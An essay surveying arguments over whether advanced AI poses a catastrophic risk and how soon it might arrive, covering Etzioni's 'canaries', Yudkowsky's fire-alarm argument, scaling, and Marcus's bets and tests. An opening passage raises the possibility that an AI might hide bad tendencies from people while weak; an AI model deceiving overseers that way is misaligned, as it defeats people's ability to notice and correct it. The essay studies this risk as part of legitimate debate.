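Several skeptics thought that people would get warning of even a real danger. In *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017), Michael Shermer, who writes about pseudoscience, quoted Eric Schmidt of Google, who asked whether people would not notice a hostile AI and turn the computers off. Shermer argued that progress in AI had been slow enough to leave time for checks at every stage. Brooks made the same point by joking that long before anyone built an evil superintelligence there would be somewhat less belligerent machines, before those some really grumpy ones, and before those some merely annoying ones. This argument assumes that a machine shows its bad tendencies while it is still weak. Dennett's warning that artificial agents would have reasons to deceive people suggests that it might not.

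Shermer also borrowed an argument from the robotics professor Alan Winfield, who listed what would have to happen for AI to become a problem. People would have to build a human-level AI, the AI would have to understand how it works, improve itself, and start consuming resources, and then people would have to fail to pull the plug. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all five is about 3%, which would still be high for a catastrophe of this size. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 33%.

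Etzioni gave the most definite account of what the warning would be in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He proposed four "canaries", abilities that machines would acquire before general AI. He named them after the birds that miners used to take underground, which collapsed before the gas reached a level that killed people. He later explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he had grown tired of speculation on both sides and wanted an empirical test.

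- Machines would formulate their own learning problems. Etzioni thought "machine learning" a misnomer, because people choose the problem, label the data and define success, and the machine does only the last step. He compared it to a baby penguin that "fishes" by eating what its parents bring back. A person who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that the parking angle was wrong and practises that.
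- Cars would drive themselves as well as people do, including in unusual situations such as someone in a wheelchair crossing the street.
- An AI doctor would interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, which is much more than reading scans.
- A program would pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his bag because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. To answer, it would have had to work out whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag, which is the kind of question that the Winograd schemas pose.

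Etzioni did not count victories at Go as warning signs, because he credited them to the human team that designed the program. He also excluded the full Turing test, because human-level AI would already be here by the time a machine passed it. His evidence was how much human work each narrow success required, not any use of shortcuts by the programs.

Etzioni concluded that if a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. He also concluded that preparing earlier because of even a tiny chance of disaster was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. He wrote that such reasoning can justify anything, since one could equally imagine a god who punishes Christians.

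One reader replied to Etzioni line by line on LessWrong and accepted most of his canaries, agreeing that machines did not yet formulate their own learning problems and that AI doctors were far away. But the reader disputed that the canaries would leave "ample time". Etzioni had chosen them as signs that human-level AI was getting close, so people who waited for them would be starting late on work that might take many years. Writing in February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, the reader compared this to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic had broken out. The reader also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager. Human-level AI might be unlikely to arrive soon, but the chance was much larger than that of a crash on today's drive, and people still wear seatbelts. Etzioni's own survey supports the reader here, because 7.5% of the eminent researchers in it expected human-level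 AI within 25 years, which makes the possibility far more credible than the one in Pascal's wager.

In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Aryeh Englander (2020) noted how much the two sides agreed on. Etzioni seemed to accept that superintelligence would be very dangerous if nobody prepared for it, and that starting after human-level AI arrived would be too late. In Etzioni's favour, Englander added that companies would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before they could put self-driving cars and AI doctors into everyday use. But those solutions might not work for a far more capable system, and a company might have the capability for some time without daring to deploy it. A commenter argued that Etzioni's conclusion depends on there being enough time after the first warning, so any real chance that he was wrong about that is a real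 chance of catastrophe.

Etzioni gave no argument for that step, and his own canaries make it doubtful. He considered machines that formulate their own learning problems the most interesting of the four, and John Etchemendy, who interviewed him at Stanford, called that canary the very best. It may also give the shortest warning, since a system that could set itself problems, gather the data and train on it could presumably help build its successor.

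As a warning sign, self-driving cars have the opposite weakness. A canary is useful in a mine because the gas that harms miners affects the bird first, but no similar link connects driving to general intelligence. If driving is unusually hard for machines, or if laws and old cars delay self-driving cars as Brooks expected, a system could match people at most intellectual work before this warning appeared.

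A canary's collapse also gives warning only if people agree that it has happened. A commenter below the LessWrong reply pointed out that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had already raised the best score by a language model on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, while people score about 92%. GPT-2 closed more than a quarter of the gap in one step, a year before Etzioni's article, and later language models solved the schemas. In October 2020 Etzioni told Etchemendy that the canaries had not yet fallen and that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He said that if he had to run a careful Turing test, he would first give the program the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays, and only then chat with it about the weather and films. He added that he was not recommending complacency.

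In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone took up the metaphor and reached nearly the opposite advice. They wanted early warnings because some harms from AI may be too great to deal with after they happen, so governments and the public need time to act in advance. To choose the warning signs, they proposed asking experts which milestones lie on the way to a particular kind of AI, mapping which milestones depend on which others, and watching the ones on which many others depend. By that standard, self-driving cars would be a good canary only if much other progress in AI depended on them.

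## The safety researchers' reply: today's weakness says little about later systems

Etzioni advised waiting for warning signs because the AI of his day could do so little. People who worried about superintelligence mostly agreed that those systems were weak, but they denied that this was much evidence about what superintelligent machines would be like or when they would arrive.

### A claim about machines that nobody has built

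Bostrom and Russell argued that if someone builds a machine far more capable than people, and its goal leaves out things people care about, the outcome will probably be disastrous. A classifier that mistakes a sports car for a horse doesn't refute this claim, which is about far more capable machines. Bostrom made a separate, cautious forecast that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and some chance of coming much sooner or much later.

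In his 2015 review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage complained that newspaper columnists were trying to debunk Bostrom's supporters by listing the limits of present AI. Bostrom thought that keeping superintelligent machines safe would be hard enough to justify serious research even if they were decades away. Brundage also reported doubts about Bostrom's position that did not rely on benchmark failures. The economist Robin Hanson saw no way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills that can't all be improved at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop the progress of machines as well as people.

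Russell answered the argument that advanced AI is too distant to worry about by comparing it to an asteroid. If astronomers found one due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He thought Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested a different comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe. The asteroid comparison shows that a distant danger can need early work, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts the danger is coming, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence.

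Russell also answered an objection similar to Davis's point that intelligence is not one quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had concluded that "smarter than humans" means nothing, since intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but survive only because people allow it. A machine could likewise lack some human abilities and still have power over people. So a shortcut that reveals one thing a machine does badly doesn't settle how much it could do with its other abilities.

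In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, thought this fair because Russell defended a weaker claim than Bostrom's. Russell's argument required only that progress continue until machines are smarter than people, not that intelligence leap suddenly. Skeptics about the speed of progress, such as Chollet, could accept that premise.

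Taylor (2016) and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, wrote that a safety method must also work on systems far more capable than existing ones. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it relied on the system lacking information it could discover or failing to find a strategy. A weak system may behave well only because it can't do otherwise, much as a network may score well only because of a copyright tag in the images.

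The safety researchers' argument is compatible with the skeptics' observations. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that you can "see a shallowness" in the AI systems of that year. In *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, an online supplement to the book, they mention that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a simple Pokémon game. They also describe how researchers beat KataGo, one of the best Go players in the world in 2022, with a predictable series of moves that exploited a blind spot. Two years later, engineers still could not make KataGo withstand such attacks.

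The safety researchers' conditional claim is about machines that don't exist yet, so the failures of existing systems can neither refute nor support it. The startup Mechanize, replying to the book, called the case for doom unfalsifiable, a charge repeated in the title of *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Support for the claim has to come from reasoning about goals and control, and from experiments on what trained systems do when they become good at pursuing an objective.

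### Fifty years away

Davis, Brooks, Ng and Mitchell also made claims about AI timelines. In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew enough to make such claims confidently.

Eliezer Yudkowsky began with inventors who misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people closest to the work couldn't foresee these advances, others were even less likely to.

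Two cases prove little, especially since Yudkowsky chose them from technologies that did arrive. AI's own history is full of people predicting breakthroughs too soon, as Mitchell pointed out. Fermi had also left a one-in-ten chance that he was wrong, and about one in ten such long shots should come true. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also called flight decades away when it really was decades away. He argued that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same fifty years before an invention as two years before, so the feeling is poor evidence about the date. A commenter compared it to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. This takes twenty rolls on average, and someone about to roll the 1 still expects to need twenty more.

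Yudkowsky then listed three reasons that heads of AI laboratories gave for thinking general AI was far away:

- They didn't know how to build it.
- They knew how laborious it was to get even current systems to work.
- They saw every day that the systems were "still stupid and lack common sense".

He replied to the first point that an invention arrives when the best-informed team can make it, so what an average researcher doesn't know is weak evidence of when it will arrive. He replied to the second that tools improve quickly. When he asked people on Twitter how long it took before one student could do in a week everything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years.

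He answered the third reason, which the skeptics themselves gave, less directly. He wrote that researchers who wait until an AI impresses them in conversation will be waiting for general AI itself. This shows that common sense would arrive too late to serve as a warning, but its absence could still tell us something about how far away general AI is.

His view of shortcuts was close to the skeptics'. He thought the first impressive tasks AI mastered would be those where people had most overestimated the intelligence required, so that a machine could do them in "some cheap cheaty way". When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, people mostly learned that chess didn't need general methods. AlphaGo seemed different to him because its builders had applied fairly general methods to Go. He admitted that nobody, including him, knew whether a victory at Go meant that general AI was ten years away.

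Yudkowsky described a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that general AI was very far away. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on the Winograd schemas, where the best result was then between 50% and 60%. Within months a new method reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but by a much smaller margin than the panelist probably expected. Yudkowsky reasonably complained that a person who knows what will be impossible in ten years should be able to list things that will be impossible in two. A skeptic could fairly answer that it may be easier to say that a whole set of abilities is far away than to say which one will come next, just as a doctor can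 be surer that a patient won't live to 120 than about how next month will go.

Yudkowsky's other evidence was a survey of 352 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues had published that year. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Another group was asked when machines could do every occupation, and its forecast was 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that people were giving the answers expected of them. A commenter suggested another explanation, and someone familiar with the survey confirmed the facts behind it. The second group had first estimated when several particular occupations would be automated, and may have given a later date for all occupations to be consistent. Either way, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is weak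 evidence, even when it favours an early date.

The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He predicted that no event short of general AI itself would do this for AI, because people could always argue about what the event meant. Etzioni's canaries were a later attempt at such an alarm, and people disagreed about what they would show.

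### Progress without new ideas

Marcus had argued that general AI would require different kinds of solutions, and Mitchell had argued that it would probably require stepping back from ever larger networks. If they were right, general AI might be a long way off. Three writers gave reasons to think existing methods might be enough.

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one above 10%, because he knew of no convincing argument against it and learning algorithms had done surprisingly well over thirty years with more data and computation. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years. He could make these modest estimates without predicting that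 shortcuts would go away.

He drew a practical conclusion that answers Ng, who had said he didn't know how to work productively on such a distant problem. If general AI may come from methods that already exist, researchers can study how to control it now. Suppose a safety method has to fit the design of the eventual system, and several designs are possible. Someone who works on the likeliest design, which has probability $p$, does useful work with probability $p$. Learning the right design in advance would therefore make the work at most

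$$\frac{1}{p}$$

times as productive. If the likeliest design has a one-in-four chance, waiting to find out gains at most a factor of four, and the waiting uses up years. The calculation assumes that the real design is on the list. Someone who agrees with Marcus that the decisive method is still unknown would reject that assumption, though Christiano thought that work on a concrete system would probably carry over to a different one.

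In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, went further than Christiano, arguing that the skeptics' preferred remedy had a record of failure. He observed that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick gains, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computation. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed features for deep learning. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning, and should stop looking for simple ways to represent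 things such as space and objects. Six months later, Marcus and Davis blamed AI's failures on its lack of such notions.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a system might lack a grasp of space now and acquire one later through training. *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) replied to Sutton within a week. Sutton's own examples give his critics some support. He acknowledged that vision networks still use convolution, an idea about images that people built in. Programs that play games can also produce their own training data, which is not possible in most of life. The history shows that people have often been wrong to say a machine can't do something without built-in knowledge, but it does not show how much computation general AI would take or whether anyone could afford it.

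OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, was the first large test of this idea in language. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern explained why shortcuts might be a stage that networks pass through. He wrote that "neural nets are lazy", meaning that a network learns superficial rules first and keeps them if training ends there. In his account, a larger model trained on more varied data reaches the limit of what those rules can do, and must learn something better to keep improving.

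He traced this through the training of a text predictor, measuring its error in bits per character, where fewer bits mean better prediction. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning which words belong together to fewer than 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People need about 0.7. Much of what people call understanding is learned in closing this small remaining gap. Choosing "she" rather than "he" for someone called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character on average, so training does little to teach this until the model has made the easier gains.

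Arithmetic shows why a network might eventually learn the better rule. A network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so at first it memorizes. But the internet contains far more sums than any table can hold, and at some point the general method takes less space than memorizing. Gwern had evidence of a similar change in games. Networks trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned each level separately and did worse on others, while networks trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. This is close to Marcus's own remedy of broadening the training space, and it goes against the view of Geirhos and colleagues that more data alone would not remove shortcuts.

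Gwern's forecast rested on a regularity that OpenAI's researchers had measured. As training used more computation, the model's average prediction error, called its loss, fell along a smooth curve:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used, measured in days of work by a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more computation would give 1.24, about 28% lower. The curve predicts the loss but not which abilities appear at which loss, and Gwern wrote that he knew of nobody who could predict that. He listed other ways the idea could have failed: the world might not contain enough text, models might use up their capacity absorbing facts without learning to reason, or abstraction might need an entirely different design.

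Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that most researchers had scoffed at GPT-3 and that many had found the paper disappointing. Some people who knew the argument well also doubted it. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong essay from before ChatGPT, accepted that language models would keep growing and that people would make wonderful things with them. But its author expected bigger models not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, he thought, but remain relatively weak at the reasoning itself. This prediction applied the Clever Hans suspicion to scaling, and unlike a general remark that AI lacks understanding, it could be disproved by later models.

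### Safety researchers who sided with Marcus

Not everyone who took the danger seriously thought it was close. *Thoughts on short timelines*, published on a website about preventing large-scale suffering, argues that general AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. In 2019 a former MIRI researcher started a long dispute on LessWrong by calling short timelines a "scam", meaning mostly that people deceived themselves. The post argued that optimistic predictions attract funding, citing a project that won over a billion euros after its founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The researcher added little to what Marcus had already said on the technical question.

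One commenter asked which of Marcus's criticisms the researcher meant, and how they bore on AI timelines. The researcher named seven, including that deep learning needs too much data, transfers poorly between domains and doesn't learn causal structure. The researcher took these together as evidence that acting strategically in the world for a month would be much harder for deep learning to learn than a game of Go. The researcher had estimated a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as DeepMind's AlphaZero had needed games of Go. The commenter would have said about 50%, with a 5% to 10% chance that it would take many fewer.

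This exchange supplied the link between the skeptics' second and third steps that their published articles mostly left out, and showed how weak it was. Marcus's criticisms are a good reason to expect that life is harder to learn than Go, but they can't establish whether it is a hundred or a million times harder, and the researcher had admitted that the figure was mostly guesswork. Others in the thread noted that the incentives could also run the other way, since eminent AI scientists usually gave long timelines and had reason to avoid association with hype. One participant, who had worried that public enthusiasm would crash and take useful research with it, came back six years later to admit having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact.

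### How much should a shortcut change the estimate?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who expected AI later than he did said his reasoning was not "probabilistic enough". Seeing no sign of general AI is still evidence, even if weak, that it isn't near. You can work out how weak the evidence is with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount to change a probability when you learn something new.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let $G$ mean that general AI arrives within 20 years, and let $F$ mean that researchers keep finding shortcut failures in the leading systems of today. Suppose you gave $G$ a 20% chance before you heard about the failures. Suppose also that you'd expect to see such failures with probability 0.98 if general AI is not near, and 0.9 if it is. Then

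$$P(G \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.8} \approx 18.7\%$$

The failures hardly change the estimate, because you would expect them whether or not general AI is within 20 years. If you think a field that close would have a 50% chance of having fixed them already, the chance of still seeing them drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and the probability of general AI within 20 years falls to 11.3%.

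The two sides disagree about how likely these failures would be if advanced AI were close. Yudkowsky's argument that distant and close inventions look alike and Gwern's argument that networks drop their shortcuts late both support a probability near 0.9. Marcus's view that the failures come from the networks' basic design supports a much lower one, since a field close to its goal should by then have found a better design. If the failures later disappear, people who chose a low probability have to raise their estimate that advanced AI is close, and those who treated the failures as the strongest evidence of distance have to raise it most.

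| Chance of seeing failures if general AI is near | Estimate if failures appear | Estimate if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18.7% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 86.2% |

A long list of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the one in the first calculation, would lower the 20% to 9.6%. But Marcus thought the failures had a single cause, and if he was right, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

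### From dates to policy

The chance that general AI causes a catastrophe by some date is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{general AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{general AI})$$

This leaves out the harm that weaker systems might do. Shortcut findings bear mainly on the first factor, the chance of general AI. If you put the second factor at 10%, again only for illustration, a 20% chance of general AI gives a risk of 2%. The weaker reading of the failures lowers this to 1.9% and the stronger one to 1.1%. To call the risk negligible, a skeptic needs either a very small starting estimate or an argument about the second factor, such as Davis's confidence in off switches or Mitchell's belief that general intelligence comes with values. A network's use of blurred backgrounds has no clear bearing on either argument. It may show that people are bad at noticing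 what a system has learned, which would be a reason to raise the second factor.

The skeptics can accept this arithmetic and still object to how people use it. Governments and researchers have limited money and attention, so they have to rank dangers by how soon they will come and how good the evidence is. In the 2010s, faulty face recognition and unsafe self-driving cars were already there to study, while no evidence supports the 10% in the last paragraph. Etzioni's mention of Pascal's wager and Mitchell's refusal to base policy on speculation both express this objection. It is a serious objection to spending heavily, or to writing detailed laws for machines whose design nobody knows, but it does not justify spending nothing, as Russell's asteroid example shows. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wants to start later should be able to produce a schedule of what they will do.

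There is also a reason to give the early dates more weight than their probability suggests. If general AI comes late, many more people will have worked on controlling it by then, so an hour of work now adds less. Christiano guessed that an hour was perhaps ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived within 15 years. Applying his guess to the 20-year example, even someone who has gone down to 11.3% should think that more than half of the value of working now comes from the case where general AI is near:

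$$\frac{0.113 \times 10}{0.113 \times 10 + 0.887 \times 1} \approx 56\%$$

The factor of ten is as soft as the other numbers, and it counts for nothing if early work turns out to be useless.

In practice the two sides were asking for similar things. The donation from Elon Musk that Brundage mentioned in 2015 was $10 million, far less than companies spent on making AI more capable. Russell closed his chapter on the debate with a joke that Slate Star Codex quotes. In it, the skeptics think that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminaries, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and the believers think the same two things in the opposite order. A couple of people are enough only if there is plenty of time, and the skeptics had argued least for that claim even though they were surest of it.

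## Did larger models overcome the failures the skeptics named?

The skeptics believed there was plenty of time mainly because AI systems lacked understanding. Several of them designed or endorsed tests that they expected such systems to fail. These tests are a fairer check on that belief than the benchmarks AI companies like to quote, because their designers tried to make them hard to cheat. By December 2026, AI systems had passed nearly all the tests that used short questions or puzzles. Most of the others have deadlines that haven't passed yet or take place in the physical world.

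| Test | Who set it | Early result | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Hector Levesque, 2010; Davis wrote many | Near chance in 2016 | Beaten in 2019, at 90% |
| Everyday reasoning prompts | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 failed 70 of 157 | A newer model passed most of the few failures Scott Alexander retried in 2022 |
| Five tests for general AI | Marcus and Davis, 2022 | Out of reach in 2022 | Open until 2029 |
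| Ten tasks | Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Forecasters favoured Marcus | Open until the end of 2027 |
| ARC, first version | Chollet, 2019 | Best contest entry 54% in 2024 | Scores too high for the test to be useful |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the model's memory |
| Four canaries | Etzioni, February 2020 | None fallen by October 2020 | One fallen, three partly or arguably |

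### What a pronoun refers to

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of intelligence than Turing's. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Replace "feared" with "advocated", and it means the demonstrators. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a clue that doesn't involve the changed word gives the right answer only half the time. Niven and Kao later balanced cue words in a similar way, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

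*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems' results on the test changed. Marcus is a co-author, and Davis had written most of the early schemas. In the organizers' 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on a version of the test than always giving the most common answer. In 2019, scores rose to 72.5% in May, 89.0% on a related set in June and 90.1% in November. A conference panelist had told Yudkowsky that nobody would reach 80% or 90% within two years, and the June result came twenty months after Yudkowsky published the story.

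Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines beat the test but deny that the machines have common sense. A person who knows that a large trophy won't fit into a small suitcase can also use that knowledge to pack a box, follow a film or plan a robot's movements, but a model trained to resolve pronouns may be able to use it only for pronouns. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in February 2011, warning that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out a pronoun because people use it to do so.

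Scores on the test rose from chance in 2016 to 90% in 2019. Its designers are probably right that the high score didn't prove common sense. But if systems can pass the test without common sense, their failure in 2016 was weak evidence about how far away common sense was. A skeptic who used the 2016 result to judge the distance to general AI would have been relying on a test that, by its designers' later account, did not measure the right thing.

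Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any set of small questions of one type could test common sense. They suggested larger tasks that are harder to mark, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

### Grape juice and bathing suits

Marcus began testing language models himself in January 2020, by giving OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginnings of short texts to continue. When a text put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. That August he and Davis tested GPT-3 in the same way. In the best-known prompt, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts because OpenAI had not given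 Marcus and Davis access to the model.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published all 157 results for the sake of disclosure. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" and discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress. They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had thrown out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly.

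In June 2022, Scott Alexander retried some of the failures on a newer version of GPT-3. He reported in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it got between five and seven of GPT-2's nine failures right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and 4.5 of the earlier GPT-3's six. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had patched the published one. He described a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a model can't do and says they need true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. He advised anyone who disliked an AI's performance to wait a year or two. Alexander admitted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a developer could fix any particular flaw in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent.

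Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied the next day that the examples themselves didn't matter. He and Davis had pointed to general weaknesses in physical, social and practical reasoning, and he saw "zero qualitative change" in those. He also noted that OpenAI might have trained the newer model on their published prompts. Davis found that because Alexander retried only prompts that the old model had failed, he could not tell whether the new one had become worse at others. When Davis ran the full set, he found a more modest improvement, and the new model did worse on some prompts.

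The 2020 results support Davis. Summers-Stay had run most prompts at two settings, one that always picks the likeliest continuation and one that adds some randomness. Alexander counted four of the six GPT-3 failures as clearly fixed, but the original GPT-3 had already passed two of those four at the other setting. It had sawn a door in half to get a table into a living room at one setting, and sensibly decided to take the table apart at the other. To see how much luck could contribute, suppose that a model never improves and gets each prompt of this kind right 45% of the time, roughly its share of successes on the full list. If you retry six of its failures, the chance that it gets at least four right is

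$$\sum_{k=4}^{6}\binom{6}{k}\,0.45^{k}\,0.55^{6-k} \approx 26\%$$

So Alexander's small sample was weak evidence of progress, although he was right about the trend.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a second reply because he agreed that they would. Marcus also expected the failures to become rarer, and guessed that it might take three paragraphs rather than one to confuse GPT-4. The two therefore disagreed mainly about what the failures meant. Marcus thought that a system that still makes such mistakes has no model of the world, however rare they become. People make silly mistakes too, so no list of prompts can settle that question unless somebody says how rare the mistakes would have to be. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had taught Marcus, admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions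 about what they could do, but denied that they were on a path to omniscience.

When Hoffmann interviewed Marcus for *Not on the Best Path*, soon after the 2024 Nobel Prizes, the example had become river-crossing puzzles, to which models gave solutions with absurd extra steps. This fits both Alexander's cycle and Marcus's claim that the same weakness kept reappearing.

### Bets for 2027 and 2029

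Marcus also made predictions with deadlines. After Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected general AI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a bet. He and Davis drew up five tests, and Fortune (2022) reported that general AI would have to pass at least three of them. The Next Web (2022) published them as predictions of what AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

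- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by working with someone who isn't an expert, without just gluing existing code together
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

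AI has come closest to passing the last of these. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a day later there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A system that can translate a new research proof into Lean can probably do the same for most published proofs, though "any proof" includes badly written ones with gaps. AI agents now write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, usually with an engineer supervising, but like human programmers they rarely write "bug-free" code. AI is furthest from being able to cook in a stranger's kitchen.

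The film test matters most to the skeptics' argument because Marcus and Davis had both said in advance what would count against them. Marcus proposed the test in 2014, and he later told Hoffmann that models sometimes came close to passing it but were far less reliable than an ordinary viewer. Davis told Robert Long in 2019 that a program able to answer questions about a story or a film would shorten his timeline.

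In late 2024, Marcus made a second bet, with Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015 and had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms set out by Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by then, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Leaving aside the pleasure of being right, those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above

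$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

By Marcus's grouping, an ordinary adult can do four of the tasks, two take an expert, and four would stretch the most capable people alive. Brundage needs eight to win, so AI must do at least two of the hardest four. Marcus could win even if AI did the other six, and his victory would then be poor evidence that general AI was far away.

Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* reports that in January 2025 the site's forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that more than two of his proposed achievements would come about before 2030, so they expected him to lose the longer-term bet. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's own prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

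### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet argued in 2017 that deep learning could not handle problems it had never met, and in 2019 he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure how well a system does this. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help little.

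ARC remained unsolved for five years, while language models grew enormously. A contest in 2024 offered $600,000 for a score above 85%, and the best entry got about 54%. Soon afterwards, Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, which scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it further by rewarding correct answers, so that it writes out many intermediate steps before it replies. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". It required a new kind of training as well as data, but o3 was still a deep network.

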